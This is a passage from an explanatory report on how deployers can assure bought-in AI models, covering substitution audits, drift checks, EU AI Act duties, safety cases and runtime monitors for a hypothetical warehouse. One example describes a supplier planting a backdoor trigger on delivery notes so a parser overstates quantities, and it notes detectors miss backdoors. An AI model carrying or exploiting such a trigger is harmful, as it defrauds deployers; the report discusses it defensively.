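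The rank-based test that Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) describe in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* works as follows:

1. Send a prompt to the service once and to the trusted copy 100 times.
2. Score every response by how unlikely its text is according to the trusted copy.
3. Record the position r of the service's response among the other 100, from 0 (lowest score) to 1 (highest).
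4. Repeat with other prompts, 100 in all.

If the two models are the same, every position is equally likely, so the values of r should spread evenly between 0 and 1. With n prompts and the positions sorted from lowest to highest, the test measures unevenness by

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ)².

For four prompts, positions of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 give a value of 0.02, while positions of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 give 0.61. A large value means the service's responses are unusual for the advertised model.

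The test was good at detecting hidden instructions and fairly good at detecting models compressed to 4 bits per weight, but it mostly missed 8-bit versions. Zhu and colleagues also show that a harmless formatting difference can easily be mistaken for a substituted model. An older test flagged one service every time because the service left out the space at the start of each response. After they restored the space, the test flagged the service only about a fifth of the time.

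Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, allow for more kinds of honest variation. Their test relies on the idea that a supplier's settings shift all the responses a little, whereas a substitute model produces individual responses that stand out. For each response, it calculates

z = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation.

The surprise of a piece of text is −ln p, where p is its probability under the advertised model. The test first adjusts for temperature, a setting that controls how random the responses are, so that the z values balance around zero. It then counts the responses with z above 3 and flags the service only if that count is higher than the trusted copy would normally produce under any of 16 to 19 legitimate combinations of settings.

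Mei and colleagues tried this on 26 ordinary endpoints that they had classified as honest. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%, within their limit of 10%. When a substitute answered 10% of 200 requests, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. With 400 requests, the test detected it at least 70% of the time in 14 settings. But in long responses, the test almost never detected one deployment of the advertised model's previous release. The rank-based test, recalibrated to allow for the same honest variation, detected none of the 10% substitutions it was tried on.

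Neither test can be applied directly to the warehouse's image service. Both need the advertised model's weights, to generate comparison responses or to calculate the probability of each piece of text, and the supplier does not release them. The tests also analyse running text, whereas the service returns a label and a score. If the warehouse paid another company to host its parser, it could compare that service with its own copy, but it would first have to show that the tests work on image inputs.

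### A daily check for the warehouse

The warehouse can compare the image service's current answers with its earlier ones. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses this approach for language models, first recording a baseline and later checking for changes. This can show that a service has changed since the baseline, but not whether the supplier was serving the advertised model to begin with.

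On the day the image service passes its acceptance test, the warehouse sends it 60 photographs of parcels and stores the complete responses. Staff label the photographs, and the warehouse keeps them private. Every morning, a program sends the same 60 files and compares the labels, confidence scores and any version name in the new responses with those in the stored responses.

The number of photographs follows from the formula for error-free trials, again assuming independent results. If an update changes a share q of responses, the probability that n photographs show at least one change is

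1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If an update changes 5% of responses, the share in Cummaudo and colleagues' study, the warehouse has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of noticing it with 60 photographs. To have the same chance of noticing an update that changes only 1% of responses, it would need 299. Comparing confidence scores also helps, because a change of scale may shift most of them even if no label changes.

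If ordinary variation between runs changed one label in 500, the 60 photographs would cause a false alarm on about 11% of days, or three times a month. The warehouse should therefore send the set several times at the start to measure this variation, and resend any photograph whose label changes before raising an alarm.

A supplier may also introduce a new model gradually. If 10% of requests go to the new model and it answers 5% of them differently, the daily check has about a 26% chance of showing a difference. Over ten days, the chance rises to 95%, provided the service chooses the model at random for each request.

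Detecting a small fall in accuracy takes far more photographs. Suppose an update turns 3.5% of answers from right to wrong and 1.5% from wrong to right, so that accuracy falls by 2 percentage points. Among 60 photographs, that is about two new errors and one correction, too few to show that accuracy has fallen. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual 95% confidence level, the warehouse would need nearly 1,000 labelled photographs that it had also sent to the old model. It can keep this set in reserve until the daily check raises an alarm.

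Chen and colleagues report that Google charged $15 per 10,000 pictures for image tagging in 2022. At that price, the daily check of 60 pictures would cost about $33 a year.

### When the answers change

Cummaudo and colleagues suggest putting a small program between the deployer's software and the service. It runs the scheduled checks and, depending on how serious a difference is, records it, sends a warning or blocks further requests. If the warehouse's check finds a difference that persists when it resends the photographs, it can respond in four steps:

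1. **Hold.** Stop accepting labels automatically and send parcels to staff. The change may have happened just after the previous morning's check, so staff should also recheck a sample of the labels accepted since then.
2. **Compare.** Send the 1,000 reserve photographs and count the new errors and corrections, separately for daylight and dusk. Check how many wrong labels would now pass the confidence threshold.
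3. **Fall back.** Switch to an older pinned version if the supplier still offers one, or to another model. The warehouse has to test the replacement and set its threshold in advance, because it won't have time during an alarm. If it has no replacement ready, staff continue to label the parcels.
4. **Accept again.** Choose a new threshold on one set of photographs and test the whole system on another, as for the first acceptance. Only then should the new responses replace the stored ones. If the program replaced them every day, it could miss a service that drifted slowly.

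If the supplier announces a change in advance, the warehouse can run each day's parcel images through both the old and new models and choose the new threshold before the supplier retires the old one.

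## What suppliers must disclose and what deployers must check

The warehouse's daily check can show that its image service has changed, but not what the supplier changed. Testing from outside also leaves other facts unknown, such as which pictures the model was trained on. For this information, the deployer depends on the supplier or on someone who has inspected the supplier's work.

| What the deployer needs | Why it matters | How the deployer can check it |
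|---|---|---|
| Training sources | The model may have seen a public test set or altered pictures | Rarely possible without the supplier's records |
| Intended use | A parser built for flat scans may fail on phone photographs | Compare it with the operating conditions |
| Results by condition, with the number of pictures | The deployer can recalculate accuracy for its own mix | Repeat part of the test on its own pictures |
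| Known failures | They show what to test first | Try to reproduce them |
| Ancestry (the models it was built from) | A warning about an earlier model may apply to this one | Compare the weights with the named ancestor's, if both are public |
| Notice of changes | The deployer needs time to retest | See whether the daily check finds unannounced changes |

### What suppliers publish

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, examined 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. A program turned each model's public files and model card into a standard list of components. Only 39.35% of the lists named a training dataset, 16.74% gave technical limitations and 9.76% included a safety risk assessment.

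The average list scored 54.31 out of 100 for completeness, but that overstates how much suppliers disclosed. Part of the score comes from items the program fills in itself, such as a serial number for the list, and no list scored below 46.6. The part that covers data, evaluation and limitations was 19.51% complete on average.

But the program may miss information that suppliers give in ordinary prose. Suppliers also seem much more willing to describe how they built a model than where it fails. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a review of 100 model cards, found that more than 90% described the model's architecture and gave evaluation metrics. About 65% included some safety evaluation, though it was often superficial.

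Less popular models probably have even less documentation. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) counted tags on 1,922,385 Hugging Face models and found that 7.1% had a tag for a training dataset and 29.6% had one for a base model. Some models without a base-model tag were trained from scratch and have no base model, but a deployer can't tell which ones from the missing tag.

### Why a model card is testimony

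A complete model card can still be wrong. Erfan and colleagues measured whether information was present, so a card with false accuracy figures would score as well as one with true figures. A model card is the supplier's own account of work that the reader didn't see. Checking it would require someone other than the supplier to examine the training records, the test images or the model itself.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites research that found a significant gap between suppliers' claimed performance and performance in independent deployments. An honest supplier may have tested on easier pictures or on an earlier version of the model. A card can also be accurate but describe a different model from the one it accompanies, as with the fake repository that copied OpenAI's card.

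### The EU's rules and their dates

The EU AI Act requires some of this disclosure, mainly for *high-risk* systems. These include systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and border control, and some systems built into regulated products such as medical devices.

The high-risk rules don't apply yet. According to National Law Review, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the date for Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The delay was partly due to missing technical standards. Only one, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026.

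Makers of *general-purpose models*, which can perform many tasks, already have separate duties. They must document their models for companies that build on them, although many free and open-source models are exempt. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, but models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

For high-risk systems, most duties fall on the *provider*. This is the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A company that builds its own high-risk system around a downloaded model can therefore be a provider from the start. The provider must put the system through a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements.

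### When a deployer becomes a provider

The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page gives three ways in which a deployer can take on a provider's duties:

- It puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It gives another system a new purpose that makes it high-risk.

Whether fine-tuning counts as a substantial modification depends largely on whether the original conformity assessment anticipated the change. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, imagines a retailer that buys a program for ranking job applicants. If the retailer also uses it to judge employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds video analysis, it has probably made a substantial modification. The answer is less clear if the retailer only retrains the program on the latest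 year of applications or lowers the cut-off for the shortlist. The EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on this in June 2026.

A legally minor change can also have serious effects. In another of Schnurr's examples, a supplier updates a program that scores patients' surgical risk, within limits that it declared in advance. A second program uses those scores to set alarm thresholds on the ward, and it may perform worse after the update even though its own code is unchanged. The warehouse would have a similar problem if a better image model used a different scale for confidence scores.

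The test for becoming the provider of a general-purpose *model* is more exact. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked*, the Commission assumes the model has changed significantly if the new training uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the deployer can't estimate that amount, the threshold for most models is a third of 10²³ arithmetic operations.

A common estimate of training computation is 6 × the number of weights × the number of pieces of data processed. If the warehouse fine-tunes a parser with a billion weights on 60 million pieces, the training takes about 3.6 × 10¹⁷ operations, roughly 1/90,000 of the threshold. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that even above the threshold, the deployer's duties would cover only its modification. These limits apply only to the model, so a deployer that puts a lightly fine-tuned model to a new high-risk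 use can still become the provider of the whole system.

### What the original supplier owes

When a deployer becomes the provider in one of these ways, the original provider has to cooperate. Article 25 now specifies that this means sharing sufficient technical documentation, describing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing where relevant. That covers much of what a deployer needs. But the duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one, and a sentence in the terms of use could be enough to do that.

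Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies a model or other component for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. Suppliers who publish components under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The rule would therefore not apply to the maker of an open-source parcel classifier, but it might apply to the maker of a large open vision-language model.

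### What a deployer has to do

A deployer that doesn't become a provider has a shorter list of duties, set out on the European Commission's *Article 26* page. It must:

- follow the provider's instructions and assign competent people to oversee the system
- make sure that input data under its control is relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose
- monitor the system, and suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities if it may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights
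- report serious incidents immediately
- keep the logs under its control for at least six months
- tell workers before using the system on them at work

A deployer that takes its own photographs controls the camera and the lighting, so the duty on input data could cover both. But Article 26 doesn't require deployers to measure accuracy on their own inputs before they start. A deployer could follow the instructions and keep every log without knowing how often the model fails on photographs taken at dusk.

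### The warehouse and the identity check

Reading delivery notes and labelling parcels are not among the listed high-risk uses, so neither article applies to the warehouse. That could change if managers used the image service to count how many parcels each employee damages and used the totals to decide on contracts or promotions. According to the European Commission's *Employment* page, systems used for decisions on the terms of work may be high-risk. The warehouse could also become a provider by giving the service this new purpose, even if it didn't change the model's weights.

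The legal class of software that processes identity documents depends heavily on its use. For example, a car-rental company might ask customers to photograph their driving licence and their face, then use software to check that the face matches the photo on the licence. The examples on the European Commission's *Biometrics* page place this kind of one-to-one check outside the high-risk class.

A consulate might use similar software to look for forged passports when it decides on visas. The European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management* page classifies this use as high-risk because the result helps officials judge whether an applicant is eligible. The page excludes document verification from a separate category, the identification of people at borders. It also treats components that work together as one system, so the consulate couldn't avoid the rules by buying the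 document reader and the risk-scoring program separately.

If the consulate uses software sold for car rental to process visas, it becomes the provider. It then needs a conformity assessment for a model whose training records it may never have seen, and the supplier may owe it no help if the terms ruled out such uses. The consulate should read those terms before it buys.

These classifications could still change. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission's guidelines on high-risk uses are a non-binding draft from May 2026, with no timetable for adoption. In any case, glare on a plastic card can hide the same digits at the rental desk as at the consulate, so the rental company has good reason to test for it even if the Act doesn't require it.

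### Government guidance and contract terms

Australian government guidance from October 2025, backed by agencies in seven other countries including the UK and the US, is non-binding and covers more than high-risk uses. Under it, organisations should identify their suppliers and subcontractors, require a list of components, keep a register of approved model versions, and test at the start and periodically afterwards. They should also put security duties into contracts and require suppliers to report vulnerabilities and incidents.

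The guidance recommends choosing models that document their training sources and known limitations. By Erfan and colleagues' figures, that would rule out most popular models on Hugging Face. Its advice to protect the data used for comparisons is easier to follow. If somebody could alter the warehouse's 60 stored photographs or the recorded answers, the daily check would be unreliable.

In a report for the UK's Alan Turing Institute, Powell and Oswald propose that the supplier and the customer together fill in a *system card* covering legal compliance, the supply chain, performance, security and ethics. Unlike an ordinary model card, it must contain evidence that the system meets the customer's requirements. They also call for guidance on what counts as good evidence, staff with the skills to review it, and contracts that oblige suppliers to share it. The report is based on a literature review,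 interviews with 28 people from government, industry and academia, and a workshop with 11 industry representatives, all carried out over four months in 2023.

The summary *AI Assurance for UK National Security* (Powell and Oswald, 2024) suggests contract clauses on audits, spot-checks and the origin of data. It also warns that reviewing system cards can become rubber-stamping if the customer doesn't examine them closely. The framework was a proposal illustrated with hypothetical cases, and Powell and Oswald recommended trials on real systems. Their interviews are good evidence of what makes assurance difficult, but they can't show that system cards improve decisions.

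For its image service, the warehouse could ask for a contract with these terms:

- 90 days' notice of any change to the weights, numerical precision, image processing, labels or confidence scores
- access to the old and new versions side by side during that time
- results by condition for each new version, and prompt notice of newly discovered failures
- a promise not to train on the warehouse's test photographs
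- the right to spot-checks, or to a report from an outside assessor

A contract can make a supplier financially liable for false statements, though it can't guarantee that the statements are true. Small customers may have little power to negotiate such terms, and a free download usually comes with a licence with no performance guarantee. Powell and Oswald accept that a customer with no relationship to the supplier has to gather all the evidence itself. The warehouse is in this position with the parser.

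### The case for outside assessment

An outside assessor could inspect what the supplier won't show to every customer. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, argue that suppliers have a conflict of interest when they assess their own models, and that testing only inputs and outputs misses some risks. Their proposals concern the most advanced general-purpose models, but much of the argument also applies to vision models. They cite the example of medical devices, where EU law already requires outside assessment of high-risk products, often including the algorithms and training data.

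The access an assessor needs depends on the test. An assessor can measure performance under distribution shift with only the model's inputs and outputs. Some backdoor searches require gradients, which show how the output responds to small changes in the input or the weights. Checking where the training data came from requires the supplier's records.

Powell and Oswald found suppliers reluctant to share intellectual property and even performance figures, and some were not open about their data because they worried about copyright. Trade secrecy is a reasonable ground for withholding weights and training methods, but a much weaker one for withholding error rates at dusk, since a competitor could learn little from them about how to build the model.

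Security is a more serious concern, because each outsider with access creates another way for someone to steal or alter the model. Tlaie and Farrell accept this and suggest that assessors sign confidentiality agreements and run their own analyses on a protected system that doesn't let them copy the weights. They would prefer assessors to work on the supplier's premises but consider that unfeasible for now. Theft isn't a concern for weights that anyone can download, but a detailed list of failures is still sensitive, since it could help a dishonest driver design a delivery note that the parser misreads.

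The cost of assurance matters most to small suppliers, and Powell and Oswald warn that it could shut start-ups out. Tlaie and Farrell would start with high-stakes uses and the most advanced models. This seems sensible, because a full inspection of a parcel classifier could easily cost more than its errors do.

For most deployers, the supplier's test pictures and training records would be more useful than the model's weights, and an assessor could examine them without taking a copy of the model. Tlaie and Farrell argue that access to a model's inner workings can reveal harmful capabilities regardless of where it is deployed, but they probably expect too much from the weights. Standard detectors miss many backdoors even with full access, and the weights don't show how a particular site's pictures differ from the training pictures.

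### What an assessor's report should contain

Tlaie and Farrell recommend that national authorities accredit assessors. This could be a workable compromise between trusting the supplier and opening its files to every customer. The assessor would see confidential material and publish only its findings, and one inspection could serve hundreds of deployers. Deployers would still have to take the assessor's word, but the assessor would have less reason than the supplier to favour the product, provided that the supplier can't choose a lenient assessor or edit the conclusions.

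A useful report for the warehouse would identify the exact version and settings of the image service, describe how the assessor chose the pictures, and break down the errors by type for each condition. It would also state what the assessor requested but didn't receive, who paid for the assessment, and which later changes would invalidate the results. A certificate that calls the service "robust" without these details would be almost useless to the warehouse.

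For example, the report might state that the service mislabelled 12 of 600 parcels in daylight and 180 of the same 600 at dusk, and that 150 of the dusk errors were missed damage. The warehouse can then estimate its own error rate from its share of dusk pictures, if its parcels and camera resemble the assessor's. It can check that assumption by testing the service on 100 of its own parcels at dusk. About 30 errors would fit the report, but 50 would mean the assessor's figures don't hold at this site.

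## Arguing that a component is safe enough when it cannot be inspected

Before the warehouse relies on its parser, it has to connect the test results, file hashes and assessor's report to a claim about its own delivery notes. It does this in an assurance case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides such a case into claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is a set of facts that a reader can trust, and an argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim.

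Most arguments also rest on assumptions, which are accepted without evidence. Suppose the warehouse claims that its parser still works as well as it did in the test. A matching hash is evidence that the files haven't changed. The argument is that the same files give the same output for the same picture. The assumption is that this month's notes resemble the ones in the test, and a sceptical manager reading the case can see that this is the part to question.

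Engineers have long written safety cases for aircraft and nuclear plants, where they design to a precise specification and can analyse most hazards in advance. Lee and colleagues argue that AI undermines this approach. Developers find out what a model can do only after training it, and often have no agreed correct answers to test it against. A supplier that hosts the model can also change it after the deployer has finished the safety case.

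### A claim for the warehouse's parser

The warehouse first has to decide how many errors it can tolerate. Suppose clerks used to type in the quantities, and a review of 1,000 old notes finds five with a wrong quantity. The warehouse could require the new system to make no more than five such errors per 1,000 notes. Lee and colleagues consider comparisons like this a weaker basis for an argument, because often nobody certified the old system either. The baseline is also imprecise, since five errors in 1,000 notes are consistent with a true rate from about 2 to 12 per thousand.

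The main claim might be that when staff photograph notes indoors, upright and with their current phones, this version of the parser and its checks together let a wrong quantity into the stock system on at most 5 notes in 1,000. The parser alone could miss its earlier target of 99 correct notes in 100 and still be usable. The claim depends on five smaller ones:

| Subclaim | Evidence | Assumption | What remains unknown |
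|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all photographs meet the operating conditions | Brightness and sharpness readings; a weekly sample that staff inspect | The readings reflect whatever makes the parser fail | Which other conditions the training pictures lacked |
| The parser gets a quantity wrong on at most 2% of notes | A test on new notes, scored by condition | Future notes resemble the tested ones | How well it reads layouts that the test didn't include |
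| The checks catch at least 90% of those errors | The parser's own errors, passed through the checks | Its future errors will be of the same kinds | Why it makes them |
| Nobody has tampered with the parser | Hashes, a weights-only file and the maker's signature | The maker was honest and careful | Whether the weights contain a backdoor |
| The parser stays as tested | Pinned files, and a new test after each library update | Staff follow the procedure | Very little, because the warehouse holds the files |

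The evidence for the last subclaim would be much weaker for the hosted image service, because the warehouse has only its daily check and the supplier's promises.

More testing can reduce most of these unknowns, but it does little about a backdoor. For example, a dishonest supplier could send 8 boxes when the warehouse ordered 10. The delivery note correctly lists 8, so staff at the door see nothing wrong, but a trigger printed on the note makes the parser return 10. That matches the purchase order, so the warehouse pays for 10 boxes.

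The warehouse could limit its claim to notes that nobody has designed to deceive the parser. Or it could have someone compare the paper note with the stock record for a random 2% of deliveries, which requires no knowledge of the trigger. A company that tried the trick 50 times would then have about a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of getting caught at least once.

### How much a check contains

If the parser gets a share e of notes wrong, and the checks catch a share c of those errors, the share of notes with an undetected error is

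e × (1 − c).

With an error rate of 2% and a catch rate of 90%, the share of notes that get through with an uncaught error is 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002, or two in 1,000. This is within the limit of five in 1,000.

This holds only if the warehouse measured the catch rate on the parser's actual errors. Changing random digits in correct transcripts and counting how many changes the checks catch would be easier, but the parser may make other kinds of error. For example, many delivery notes list the quantity ordered beside the quantity delivered, and a parser can copy the wrong column. This causes an error only when the two quantities differ, and the parser's output then matches the purchase order, so checking it against the order will never reveal the error.

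Suppose these column errors make up 30% of all errors, and the checks catch none of them but catch 98% of wrong digits. The checks then catch 0.70 × 0.98, or about 69%, of all errors, and 6.3 notes in 1,000 get through with an error. The warehouse would miss its limit even though its checks did very well on the artificial errors.

Staff must also correct the errors that the software flags. If the software flags 95% of errors and staff correct 95% of those, the catch rate is about 90%. At a 2% error rate, the warehouse needs about 5,000 notes to measure the catch rate on 100 errors. If the checks catch 90 of those 100, the true catch rate could be from about 82% to 95%, which means between 1 and 3.6 uncorrected errors per 1,000 notes.

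### When the light is dim

The catch rate could easily fall to 50% on dim photographs if staff settle each flagged case by looking at the same photograph that the parser misread. In the experiments with vision-language models, both the models and people did much worse on dark pictures.

| | Notes the parser gets wrong | Errors caught | Undetected errors per 1,000 notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good light | 2% | 90% | 2 |
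| Dim light, same error rate | 2% | 50% | 10 |
| Dim light, higher error rate | 6% | 50% | 30 |

If 20% of notes are dim and the parser's error rate stays at 2%, there are 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6 undetected errors per 1,000 notes, which is still within the limit. If the parser's error rate on dim notes rises to 6%, there are 7.6 per 1,000, which exceeds the limit.

Combining the parser's average error rate of 2.8% over all notes with the 90% catch rate from good light gives an estimate of 2.8 undetected errors per 1,000 notes. The real figure is higher because the parser and the checks get worse on the same notes.

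The warehouse could have clerks type in every dim note from the paper. If the clerks still made 5 errors per 1,000, the overall rate would fall to 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 5 = 2.6 per 1,000. But they would be typing a fifth of all notes, so improving the light may well be cheaper.

### Bought-in components in medicine and road vehicles

Makers of medical devices have long dealt with software components whose history they don't know. The international standard for medical device software, IEC 62304, calls these software of unknown provenance. In the 2006 edition, as amended in 2015, the term covers generally available software not developed for medical devices, and older software without adequate development records.

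The standard requires the manufacturer to identify the exact version of such a component, but not to reconstruct how it was developed. If a failure could injure someone, the manufacturer also has to specify what the component must do and what hardware and software it needs, consider in the risk analysis what happens if it fails, and review any list of known faults the supplier has published.

Most of this would suit a pretrained model, but the list of faults is a problem. An ordinary program might have a fault that its maker can describe precisely, such as crashing on long file names. A parser that misreads 2% of notes has no list of such faults, and suppliers often publish nothing about a model's limitations.

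In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It supplements ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which covers systems that work as designed but not well enough for the situation, such as an image service that performs poorly at dusk. The specification gives guidance on datasets, assurance arguments and monitoring after release. A carmaker can apply the dataset guidance to its own test pictures, but it depends on the supplier's records for the pictures used to train a bought-in model.

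PAS stands for "publicly available specification", a provisional type of document. Under ISO's rules it lasts three years, and ISO can extend it once, for up to three more, before replacing or withdrawing it. ISO is therefore due to decide by the end of 2027 whether to extend, replace or withdraw the 2024 text.

### Learning assurance in aviation

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, deals with reused models directly. Its approach is called *learning assurance*. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) describes this as everything a developer does to be confident enough that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process. Developers of ordinary aviation software work from written requirements, but a network's behaviour comes from data and training, so EASA also wants evidence about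 those.

EASA's concept paper of March 2024, known as Issue 02, allows developers to build on open-source or commercial models that someone else has trained. The developer has to:

- compare the model's intended behaviour, operating conditions and performance with what the new use requires, and check its documentation and licence
- prepare its own test data for the new operating conditions
- identify the functions it doesn't need and deactivate them
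- keep track of the versions of the model and its documentation

The objectives that concern training are the difficult ones. The developer can rely on the supplier's documentation, but if that is insufficient, the developer has to meet them itself. This may be impossible for a model like the warehouse's parser, because the developer can't document a training run that took place elsewhere and left no public records. EASA accepts reverse engineering to fill gaps in the records when a developer moves an existing system to a stricter level of assurance. Reverse engineering might recover a network's design from its files, but it is unlikely to recover a list of the training images.

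Deactivating unused functions is also hard with a vision-language model. The model uses the same weights to read a table, describe a photograph, or follow an instruction printed on the page, so there is no separate part to switch off. A developer can restrict the inputs and reject outputs in the wrong format, but the unwanted abilities remain in the weights.

If a developer fine-tunes a pretrained model, EASA applies all of its learning objectives to the new training and still requires an analysis of the original model's functions. Fine-tuning can therefore make the assurance case longer, even when it greatly improves accuracy.

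Access to the training data would not prove that the data cover the deployer's conditions, either. *Machine Learning Application Approval* (MLEAP Consortium, 2024), from a two-year research project for EASA, reports on tests of ways to measure whether a dataset is complete and representative. None measured either property directly. The results were useful but vague, and experts still had to interpret them. A supplier that opened all its records would still give the deployer much better evidence.

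These objectives aren't binding yet. In November 2025, EASA published proposed specifications on trustworthy AI, which AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) describes as the first part of a two-stage proposal. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the requirements don't depend on any particular technology. EASA also published a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper in June 2026, so the treatment of reused models may still change. In February 2026, Werner and colleagues wrote that aviation had no certification process for AI-based systems, though they expected the first industry standards, ED-324 and ARP6983, later that year.

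Some less critical systems have fitted into the existing processes. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) mention a runway-sign classifier among the examples that reach level C, the middle of aviation's five assurance levels. They write that the standard methods are not enough at higher levels.

In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) states that an AI tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. A check that catches 90% of errors wouldn't meet this condition, and fully verifying a delivery note could take as long as typing it in. The approach works best where checking an answer is much easier than producing it.

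### Confining the model

In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose building systems such as vehicles, drones and robots so that their safety doesn't depend on trusting the model. The model turns sensor data into explicit statements, such as what an object is, where it is and how certain those estimates are. A written contract sets out the conditions under which the model should be reliable and the properties its outputs should have. While the system runs, a monitor checks for violations of the contract and, if it finds one, hands control to a simpler controller that engineers have verified.

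The proposal is a research agenda rather than a finished system, but the warehouse can build a simple version of it:

1. A program measures the brightness and sharpness of each photograph. If either is outside the tested range, the note goes to a clerk.
2. The parser returns article numbers and quantities in a fixed format, or "unknown" for anything it can't read.
3. Another program checks that each article exists and compares each quantity with the purchase order.
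4. The stock system accepts the note only if it passes every check. Otherwise, a clerk works from the paper.

The parser never writes directly to the stock database. If it fails completely, warehouse staff go back to typing in notes, which is slow but familiar. A drone can't stop in mid-air and wait for a person to take over, so its backup controller must be able to fly it.

The warehouse's fallback also needs enough capacity. If a lamp fails and the first check rejects all 300 notes on a busy evening, typing them at two minutes each takes ten hours. Staff may then be tempted to lower the brightness limit, which would invalidate the assurance case when the parser is least reliable.

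### Checking every possible input

Christensen and colleagues study systems that warn pilots about a possible collision and recommend a manoeuvre. Designers calculate the best advice for each situation in advance and store it in a table. The full table takes up hundreds of gigabytes, but a recent flight computer has 512 megabytes of memory. A neural network can reproduce the table in much less space, though it gets some entries wrong.

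A *Safety Net* corrects those errors as follows:

1. Developers train a small network to reproduce the table.
2. They run it on every entry and record each one where its answer differs from the table's.
3. They store the correct answers for those entries in a second, much smaller table.
4. In flight, the program looks in the small table first and uses the network only if the situation isn't there.

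In the best designs, the network was right on at least 97% of entries. For a table with a million entries, the program would store at most 30,000 exceptions, and the combined system would then match the original on every entry. Christensen and colleagues shrank a simplified system for horizontal manoeuvres by a factor of almost 1,000, and one for vertical manoeuvres by a factor of more than 10.

This is a far stronger result than any test on a sample, and it doesn't require anyone to understand the network. Even a poor network would be safe, because the second table would just be larger. But "correct" means only that the system agrees with the original table, so any bad advice in that table remains. The check also covers only the listed situations. A real aircraft will usually be between two of them, and that case needs a separate argument.

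The method requires a complete list of possible inputs and the right answer for each, which nobody can produce for photographs. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for classifiers, contains 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. If each value has 256 possible levels, there are 256^150,528 different images, a number with more than 362,000 digits. Even a black-and-white picture of 10 by 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, and a computer that checked a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all. Most possible images are meaningless noise, but nobody can list the ones that look like delivery notes.

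The warehouse can still exhaustively test the simple programs that confine the parser. A program that compares two quantities from 0 to 9,999 has only 100 million possible pairs of inputs, which a computer can run through in minutes. Testing every pair could expose a mistake such as reading "1,000" as 1.

### Can a monitor recognise an unfamiliar picture?

Confining a model in this way depends on a monitor that can detect when the model is outside the conditions it can handle, but recognising an unfamiliar picture may be as hard as reading it. If the monitor is another neural network, it can fail on the same pictures. If it is a simple program that checks the model's output, it may not detect an error such as 10 misread as 70, because both are valid numbers.

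Zheng and colleagues accept much of this, writing that distribution shift inevitably carries over into the explicit statements that the rest of the system checks. They propose that components pass on their uncertainty and report "unknown" when conditions are outside the contract. But this relies on a model's confidence dropping when it is likely to be wrong, and some models stay almost as confident in dark scenes while their accuracy collapses.

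A better reply is that the monitor can accept only what passes a set check, so it doesn't always have to recognise unfamiliar pictures. A fixed formula measures brightness the same way for any picture, so a dim note goes to a clerk whether or not the parser could have read it. The monitor can also use information from outside the picture. A scale under the pallet will weigh 10 boxes correctly however strange the delivery note looks, so a record of 70 boxes would stand out.

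These checks create extra work, because the monitor will reject many notes that the parser would have read correctly. They also miss errors when a picture is unusual in a way nobody thought to measure and the parser's wrong answer happens to agree with the other records. The warehouse can estimate how many such errors get through only by checking a random sample of the notes that passed.

The reply is much weaker for the image service. No purchase order records whether a parcel is dented, and a damaged parcel usually weighs the same as an intact one. The brightness check still works, but otherwise the warehouse has to rely on its test results and on people who look at a sample of the parcels themselves.
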